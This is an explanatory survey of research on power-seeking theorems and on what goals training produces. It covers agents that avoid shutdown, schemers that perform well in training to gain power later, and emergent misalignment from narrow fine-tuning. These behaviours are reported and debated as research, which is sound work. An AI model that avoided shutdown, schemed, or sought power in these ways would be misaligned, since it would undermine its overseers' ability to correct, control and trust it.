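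Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a goal its orbit. They prove that if two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and the options after one include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, then at least half of the goals in every orbit make the action with more options at least as good as the other. They also prove that when an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, then for any single resting place, most goals lead the agent elsewhere. Because a shutdown state is usually a single resting place, most goals lead the agent to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to keep away from the nearest ghost, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

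An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action lets the agent reach any of three states where it can stay, while another leads more directly to only two of them. When rewards are random, the first action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. The second is still optimal for two-thirds of goals, because for those goals the first action only takes a longer route to the same state.

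### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that learn

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be good at maximising anything. It only has to be retargetable. In a simplified Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

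- An agent that maximises utility ends up with fruit in four of the six.
- An agent that perversely picks the outcome with the lowest utility also ends up with fruit in four.
- An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to end up with fruit in two of the orders and has an even chance in the other four.
- An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable, and rearranging its utilities makes no difference.

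Their general theorem also gives a minimum size for the majority. Suppose each of $n$ rearrangements turns any goal that leads the agent to choose $A$ over $B$ into one that leads it to choose $B$ over $A$, and the resulting goals are all different. Then at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit favours $B$ or is neutral. In the example of the robot in the hall, $n = 3$, which again gives 75 per cent.

The result can reverse when the goals score something else, so counting goals requires first deciding what they score. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If its goals score only the first action, four-fifths of the rearrangements favour a different action, so most goals lead the player to die. If they score where the player ends up, most goals lead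 it to survive.

Real agents get their goals through training, which rules many goals out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the goals that remain, which are those under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so both "get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

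Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for any new state that the agent could keep revisiting gives a goal that fits the training just as well. If the agent is patient enough, each swap turns a goal that leads the agent to shut down into one that doesn't. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

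Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from all those that fit. They present this as a simplification, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative. The uniform choice lets them infer a high probability from a majority of goals, and they call for research into how likely this assumption is to hold.

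### Relabelled goals can differ in difficulty

These theorems compare positions by the number of goals they serve, and they count every relabelled goal as much as the original. This equal weighting makes no difference for an agent that always finds the best policy without using any resources, but relabelling can turn an easy goal into one that no real agent can achieve.

For example, suppose one goal for the switch panel scores 1 when every switch is on and 0 for every other setting. Another scores 1 only for the setting that encodes the two prime factors of the 617-digit number on the lock, smaller factor first. Swapping the scores of these two settings turns one goal into the other, so the goals belong to the same orbit and count equally. An agent that knew both settings could reach either one easily, but finding the second requires factoring the number. Both goals are short to state, since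 the number is enough to specify the second goal.

The theorems therefore cannot show that hard goals are rare or that easy ones are common, because they assume that goals don't differ in difficulty. Turner and colleagues discuss part of this problem in an appendix. They point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They imagine a world with $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions in every state. Going left leads to a state where half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. Going right leads to a state with three outcomes, where one action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. POWER is usually higher on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in effect it has two outcomes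 on the left and one on the right. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring such an agent's POWER by the best policies it knows.

This can shrink or eliminate the majority of goals that favour staying on. If the robot can't open the door to the workshop, its options are off and two rooms, and the share of goals that favour staying on falls from three-quarters to two-thirds. If it can't open the garden door either, its only options are off and the cellar, and the goals split evenly.

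Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, which was too poor at exploring to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. DQN stays in that room whatever values are assigned to the game's keys, swords and other items, so nobody can retarget it to the rest of the level. A better algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay in the first room if a key were worth more than a sword, but would leave to get the sword if the sword were worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve, and that their tendency to seek power will grow as a result.

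Even a nearly hopeless goal, however, can give an agent a strong reason to seek power. Suppose an agent cares only about producing a file whose SHA-512 hash is zero, and it can test $2^{100}$ files in the time it has. Its chance of success is about 1 in $2^{412}$. A million times as much computing power would make success about a million times as likely, so the agent should accept even a 99 per cent risk of destruction to get that power. Difficulty removes the incentive only when extra resources don't help, or when the agent also cares about something it can achieve.

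### Weighting goals by simplicity

Even if every goal were equally achievable, they might not all be equally likely. Consider four goals for the robot in the hall, each of which scores one outcome 1 and the other three 0. If they count equally, three of the four favour staying on. The simplicity prior instead halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. Suppose the goal of being off takes one bit to describe and each of the others takes three. The goal that favours off then has a weight of 1/2, and the others have 1/8 each, or 3/8 together. Dividing by the total of 7/8 gives

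$$\frac{1/2}{7/8} = \frac{4}{7} \text{ for off}, \qquad \frac{3/8}{7/8} = \frac{3}{7} \text{ for staying on}.$$

A difference of two bits is enough to reverse the majority.

This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem, which is also about rearrangements when it is applied to probability distributions over goals. The distribution above has four arrangements, with the heavy weight on off, the workshop, the garden or the cellar. In the last three, staying on is favoured by six-sevenths to one-seventh. Most arrangements therefore favour staying on, but the one that describes this robot doesn't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" gives every arrangement equal weight, and that some may be more likely in practice. They also note that people have prior information about an AI's reward function, because its designers usually try to specify a good one.

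We can derive the general limit in a few steps, although it isn't one of their theorems. Let $\varphi$ be a relabelling of outcomes, $U$ a utility function and $w(U) = 2^{-K(U)}$ its weight under the simplicity prior.

1. Joining a program for $U$ to a program for $\varphi$ takes $c$ bits of connecting code, so the relabelled goal $\varphi U$ satisfies $K(\varphi U) \le K(U) + K(\varphi) + c$.
2. Undoing $\varphi$ takes about as many bits as applying it. Relabelling therefore changes a goal's weight, up or down, by a factor of at most about $2^{K(\varphi)}$, leaving out the constant.
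3. Suppose that $U$ favours off and that $n$ relabellings turn it into $n$ different goals that favour staying on. The first step guarantees these goals a combined weight of at least

$$2^{-c}\, w(U) \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{-K(\varphi_i)}.$$

4. In the coin-flip picture of the simplicity prior, each $2^{-K(\varphi_i)}$ is the chance that a different program turns up, so these numbers add up to at most 1, however large $n$ is.
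5. The guaranteed weight is therefore never more than $w(U)$. Counting alone gave staying on a majority of $n$ to 1, but with simplicity weights the same argument can't guarantee more than a tie.

The goals that favour staying on could weigh much more than this guaranteed minimum, but counting them can't guarantee that they hold a majority of the weight. On some universal computers, the single digit 0 is a complete program for the goal of being off, and every other program starts with 1. All the other goals together then have a weight of at most 1/2, however many there are, so they can't outweigh the goal of being off.

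That computer is as contrived as a language with "make paperclips" built in, but something similar happens in more natural languages. Specifying one of a million rooms takes about 20 bits, so each goal of being in a particular room loses a factor of about a million in weight. This cancels the advantage of there being a million such goals. The comparison then depends on how many bits it takes to describe the goal of being off, compared with a goal that picks something from the list of rooms. Some rooms may also have short descriptions of their own, such as "the largest", so one has to look at the short goals themselves to find out which side has more weight.

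The second step also guarantees that neither side's weight is zero. If swapping "off" with some room takes ten bits, including the connecting code, then goals that favour the room have at least about a thousandth of the weight of goals that favour "off". Turner has claimed only this kind of result for simplicity priors, that they can't make power-seeking goals negligible. But the relabelling depends on the world, so the guarantee may be much weaker if the world is complicated.

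### Tarsney's version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doesn't rely on rewards or Markov decision processes. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it arrives at one of finitely many outcomes. Its options at any point are the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws its utility function at random under three conditions:

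- Symmetry: relabelled utility functions are equally likely.
- Regularity: every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The agent has no chance of being indifferent between all outcomes.

Simplicity priors violate the symmetry condition, but some of Tarsney's results don't need it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, no goal does worse in the first position and some do better. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything strictly prefers it. Both proofs compare the same goal in two positions without relabeling anything, so they work for simplicity priors too.

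Symmetry matters when the two positions offer different options, so that one contains only a relabelled copy of the other. The robot's choice was of this kind because it could no longer reach the off state after entering the hall. If it could still switch itself off there, it would keep every option it had before, and even a robot that wanted to be off would only be delayed by going in. Tarsney similarly argues that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened without it.

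According to Tarsney, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that results like these are interesting, because "power" can be defined in a way that makes its usefulness tautological. One such definition is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative. For example, an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every direction. The results also cover more specific aims, such as free information, which an agent can always ignore. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have this form, because almost every action closes off some possibilities that another would have left open.

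Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. His example works with any number of outcomes, say ten. In one position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each. Which position is better depends on how easy the agent is to please:

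| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it can eliminate an outcome | Expected utility if it can boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants to avoid the bad outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants the best chance of getting it. Relabelling changes which outcomes score highly but not how many do, so it never turns the first type of agent into the second. The symmetry condition therefore doesn't determine which type is more common. Predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about how it got its goals.

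The incompleteness matters much less if an agent has a chance of getting absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could also choose any lottery over outcomes, so it could not do better in any other position, whatever its goal and however one weights the goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney describes absolute power as an idealisation, and computational complexity is one reason it would be hard to attain. For example, an agent that controlled every factory and army on Earth still could not, as far as anyone knows, produce a file with a hash of zero.

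This exception could make the theorems more relevant to a machine far more capable than everyone else combined. But if future agents live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may then be of fairly little use for predicting what those agents will do.

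### From keeping options open to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the theorems in several papers, including *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which raises five challenges to them, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that agents usually value several things at once and won't necessarily pursue power at the expense of the others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophic risk needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

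Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, this aversion is no more likely than an equally strong attraction, so agents may still tend towards power on balance. This reply again depends on symmetry. It works if we know nothing about the agent, but it loses force if the developers have tried, with at least some success, to give the agent scruples.

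Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues draw a conclusion about conquest from a result about shutdown. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that resists shutdown need not want to harm anyone, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales also has a reason to put itself in a good position to do so. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anybody's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it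 to others to work out when this happens.

Thorstad also objects that the counting method can favour harmless outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move freely but never leave, and can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most goals favour going in. Thorstad argues that either the danger has an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them like being off. He has some sympathy for the second answer. But if many similar states can count as one, the number of states is not good evidence about what agents would do.

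Simplicity weights give a more sensible answer here. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states, one for each number of sheep, and the alternative is the hall with three rooms. If every goal of being in one particular state counts equally, 99.7 per cent of these goals are achieved in Dreamland. But specifying a number of sheep takes about ten extra bits, so the 1,000 new goals together weigh only about as much as the single goal of being off did before. Dividing an outcome into many similar ones can be enough to create a majority under equal counting, but it makes little difference under the simplicity prior.

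Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearrangements have no effect on what an agent actually wants. A robot that gives its highest score to being off will switch itself off, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements would have kept it on. The other goals matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after slightly different training. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this with a model in which training doesn't determine the scores of unvisited states. But they assume that all the goals still possible after training are equally likely, which is the point in dispute.

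Turner has since become a critic of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, one of his own essays on the theorems, calling the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that rewards usually only update the network during training. If he is right, even a correct count of reward functions would not show what a trained agent wants, because training does not simply give the agent one of those functions as its goal.

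## Simplicity priors and the goals that training produces

If training does not give an agent its reward function as a goal, the goal depends on what the training process tends to find. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors or raises its reward. Usually, many parameter settings perform equally well in training but lead the network to behave differently in other situations. A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these settings over others.

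One argument uses this bias to predict what agents will want:

1. Among the functions that fit its training, a network tends to end up with a simple one.
2. An agent's goal is part of the function it computes, and some goals take fewer bits than others to specify, given what the network already represents.
3. So if several goals fit the training equally well, the agent will probably end up with one of the simpler ones.

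The simplicity argument does not depend on how achievable a goal is, so it favours even the zero-hash goal, which is short to describe but infeasible to achieve. It also does not affect either form of the orthogonality thesis, because both are about which agents could exist.

### What networks find simple

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 128 bits can record the network's output for all of them, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, and these were simple. If all functions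 were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. They estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude.

A network answers "no" to every input if one parameter near the output is negative enough, almost regardless of the other parameters, so a huge number of parameter settings compute that function. Fewer settings compute a function with no pattern, because many parameters must have the right values at once.

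"Simple" here means low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to the method behind zip files. It is the number of new patterns that appear when the 128 bits are read from left to right. It stands in for description length, which no program can compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

The simplicity bias found in random networks might not be what makes trained networks do well on new examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias, using a type of network whose bias gets weaker as its initial random parameters get larger. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. $2^{64}$ functions fit the training examples, and a learner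 that picks one uniformly at random does no better on the test than tossing a coin. Strongly biased networks predicted the correct function much better than weakly biased ones when it was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

The strength of the bias matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each one falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, so the two effects cancel:

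$$P(K) \approx 2^{K} \times 2^{-K} \times \text{constant}.$$

A random network of this kind is therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to make up for their small number.

If goals followed the same rule, any particular simple goal would be more likely than any particular complicated one, but an agent would be about as likely to have some 100-bit goal as some 20-bit goal. The bias would therefore be a good reason to bet on the simpler of two named goals that both fit the training, but not much reason to expect the agent's goal to be simple.

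An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports the same general pattern for two standard image datasets. It describes simplicity as one of many biases that networks probably have, and attributes much of the progress in models like GPT-4 to biases that go well beyond simplicity.

A bigger problem for the argument is that these experiments measured the simplicity of functions, and an agent with a simple goal can compute a very complicated function. "Win at chess" is a short goal, and a short program could in principle find the best move in any position by searching through every possible game. But a zip program could probably barely compress a list of the best moves in a million positions. A bias towards functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore differs from a bias towards short goals, and it may even work against an agent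 that uses a long calculation to get from a short goal to its actions.

### Short programs and fast programs

The simplicity prior does not account for a program's running time. Suppose an agent has to open the lock by entering a prime factor of the 617-digit number it displays. One program stores a prime factor and is about 1,100 bits long. Another tries every possible divisor and is perhaps 200 bits long, but it would take longer to finish than the stars will last. The prior still gives the shorter program about $2^{900}$ times as much weight.

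A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, gives the program with the stored factor a score of about 1,110. The program without the stored factor needs roughly $2^{1023}$ steps, so it scores more than 1,200 and gets less weight.

A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. It can do a longer calculation only by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, as language models do when they reason in words. Because of this limit, the difficulty of planning can influence which terminal goals an agent learns. A robot in the paperclip workshop could value only paperclips and work out each time that it needs wire. Or it could value wire for its own sake as well, which leads to the same behaviour as long as wire is always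 useful in training. Adding wire to the robot's goals takes extra bits but saves time. If training puts enough weight on speed, an agent whose goal is harder to plan for is more likely to end up valuing some of the means as well.

A chess program plays worse if it treats means as ends, but only because it has time to look ahead. A network that has to respond in a few hundred steps may do better by treating them as ends.

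### How much shorter one goal can be

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers how many parameters a simpler goal would save a large network. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. He considers this a conservative estimate. But the network needs most of these concepts anyway, so the relevant number is how many extra parameters it takes to turn one of them into a goal. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complex concept, but it isn't clear that pursuing it takes any more parameters once the network understands both.

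To put a limit on the difference, Carlsmith imagines a network with $2^{50}$ concepts. A 50-bit pointer can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the concept with the shortest pointer instead of an average one saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether that is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. If a shorter goal helps only by freeing parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, saving 50 parameters hardly matters. But gradient descent might also favour simple functions regardless of reward, as the experiments on small networks suggest. If this bias resembles the simplicity prior, a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely as the other.

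Carlsmith doubts that simplicity has this much influence. If it did, he argues, training should produce agents with the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal was unrelated to their training. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest goal. He finds it more plausible that the agent's goal would be something that training had made prominent. If prominence in training also makes a concept easier to use as a goal, then prominence favours the goal that the developers intended and others similar to it.

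### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith's main subject is whether an AI might do well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for each gold coin it collects during a training episode. The counting argument for expecting a schemer goes as follows:

1. An agent that collects coins for any other reason must have a fairly specific goal. It has to value coins, or reward, or something closely tied to them.
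2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it sees that collecting coins now will help it later.
3. There are therefore many more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't think the fourth step follows as it stands, because it treats all the agents that fit the training as equally likely. For example, even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer much about where he ate unless we know which food he prefers. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have strong reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this argument is "unprincipled and informal".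 He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so more than $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. The network generalised to new problems, whereas by the counting argument it should only have memorised the examples.

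Belrose and Pope also cite another experiment, which shows that networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Researchers rewarded a network for failing on new examples. It got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance afterwards, and its parameters were close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training doesn't produce these bad solutions, even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

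Several readers answered that the arithmetic example refutes only one way of counting. Simple functions correspond to many more parameter settings than complex ones, so someone who counts settings instead of functions will expect the network to learn addition. Valle Pérez and colleagues' results on random networks support this answer. One reader said counting and simplicity describe the same thing, because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free, and each combination of their values counts as a separate possibility. Another reader asked what counting adds once simplicity has determined how much weight each function gets.

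Weighting by simplicity makes the arithmetic prediction correct, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for the prediction about goals, because the differences in simplicity are much larger in arithmetic. A table of all 100 million answers takes about 1.4 billion bits, far more than the rule for addition. Belrose and Pope suggest that a memorising network could be simple if it gave the same answer to every new problem. But it would have to recognise the 992 problems it had seen, and specifying that many arbitrary pairs out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. The correct rule is therefore much simpler than any alternative that fails on most new problems, whereas an unwanted goal can be just as simple as the intended one.

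Carlsmith's 50-bit pointers show what follows. Under the simplicity prior, each of the $2^{50}$ possible goals has a weight of about $2^{-50}$. If nearly all of them would lead a clever enough agent to collect coins in training, then the unwanted goals together outweigh the intended one by about $2^{50}$ to 1. Now suppose that scheming requires extra machinery or extra computation, which makes each schemer less likely by a factor of $2^b$. The odds become

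$$\text{schemer} : \text{intended goal} \approx 2^{50-b} : 1.$$

A schemer is the likelier result if $b$ is less than 50, and the intended goal is likelier if $b$ is greater.

Nobody knows what $b$ is. A schemer has to work out that cooperating will serve its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith supposes that deciding to cooperate takes at least ten steps of reasoning in a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 in a row, so it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. The simpler goal saves only one twenty-billionth of the parameters, a far smaller share, and he concludes that the extra reasoning is probably the larger disadvantage. Under Levin's measure, the reverse is true, because increasing the running time by 0.1 per cent adds only $\log_2 1.001$, or about 0.0014 bits, far less than the 50 bits that the simpler goal saves. Which effect is larger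 in practice depends on the rate at which training trades length against time, and no experiment has established that rate for large networks.

Carlsmith also points out that a large advantage in numbers may be easy to overcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half the remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough, and a large training run may involve more than a million. But a step can't single out schemers unless something distinguishes them from other agents, and a perfect schemer earns the same reward. The difference has to come from the extra computation that scheming takes or from training the agent before it is able to scheme.

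Results from simple agents are encouraging but inconclusive. In CoinRun, agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay used this to argue that a little variety in training can rule out many unwanted goals. Another replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about agents that would have a reason to do well in training whatever their long-term goal.

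### Narrow and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of examples, can show more directly which of two dispositions training tends to produce. Researchers have found that when the examples are harmful in one narrow way, such as containing insecure computer code, a language model may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. The examples fit a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless just as well as one that is harmful in general.

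*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a single "rank-1 adapter" is enough to produce the broad effect. Such an adapter leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and adds a correction to one grid of them. The correction is built from only two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid, which has 25 million entries, the two lists contain 10,000 numbers in total. The paper's models had as few as 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in earlier work, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, up from 67 per cent.

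A simplicity bias could explain why the harm spreads. If the model already has a general concept of harm, the broad disposition needs only a pointer to that concept, whereas "do harm, but only when writing code" also needs a condition. If the condition takes ten bits, the simplicity prior favours the broad disposition by about 1,000 to 1. But "write insecure code" could also be a single concept with an equally short pointer, in which case neither disposition has an advantage. Before publishing the discovery, researchers surveyed experts, who found the result highly unexpected, so the simplicity explanation had not led them to predict it.

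Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions that ordinary fine-tuning might have missed. They trained one model on one harmful subject using 29 learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. None produced a model that fitted the harmful examples as well as before but behaved clearly better on other subjects. This is limited evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach, because a narrow solution could exist that none of the schedules came near.

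Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the harmful training, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This fits the idea that how easily a network acquires a new disposition depends on what it already represents. But the harm spreads unevenly across questions, which one would not expect if training had simply given the model the goal of doing harm.

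Measurements of the effect also depend on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines why researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test, since longer prompts substantially changed how misaligned the same models appeared.

### Rewards that are slow to learn from

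Training can also fail to instil a goal because the reward gives it too little to work with. Many developers train language models by having a second model, called a reward model, score their answers. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to produce, training has almost no information about which answers to encourage. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

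$$\left(\text{reward variance}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is taken over the model's own answers at the start of training. The constant depends on the model, among other things. A reward can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still teach arbitrarily slowly, if it barely separates the likely ones. The same reward may work well for another model that already gives a wider range of answers.

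In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used one high-quality reward model as the true standard and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several imitations of it. One imitation ranked every pair of answers exactly as the standard did, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. The others had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own answers. The perfectly accurate imitation improved the language model more slowly than the inaccurate ones, even by the true standard. After one pass through the data, improvement by the true standard had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers.

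For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imitations worked better than training on the true standard, which had a variance of 0.256. But progress with an imitation levels off sooner, and the model may eventually get worse as it learns to exploit the imitation's mistakes.

The theorem shows that a goal can be easy to plan for and still be hard to train. Suppose the switch panel has 400 clauses and no two share a switch, so anyone who reads the formula can satisfy it at once. A language model that starts by setting all 1,200 switches at random satisfies every clause with probability $(7/8)^{400}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-24}$. If it earns a reward of 1 for satisfying everyone and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is also about $6 \times 10^{-24}$. If its reward is the share of clauses it satisfies, the variance is about 0.0003. Leaving out the constants, the theorem's minimum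 training time is about 3.5 million times as long for the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards have the same best policy, so a developer who wants unanimity can train with the graded one. The agent may then come to value the number of contented people instead of unanimity, because both goals fit its training.

For the zero-hash goal, no known graded reward would help, because a near miss gives no information about how to do better. Training on success alone could not give an agent this goal, but the agent might still acquire it from written instructions or by generalising from easier tasks.

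### Whether training produces a goal at all

Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a trained network has a goal separate from its behaviour. They argue that a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for several operation plans and uses a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system contains something that looks like a goal. But if it considers more and more plans, they expect it to settle on ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers. If they are right, the length of the formula inside the system is a poor guide to what the system will do.

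Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they fail. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one another. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence":

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

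Scores range from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading models of 2025, and Qwen3 models of different sizes.

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as successful but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

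Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that their tasks had well-defined targets and that the results could differ if developers reward the wrong thing, because that produces consistent errors.

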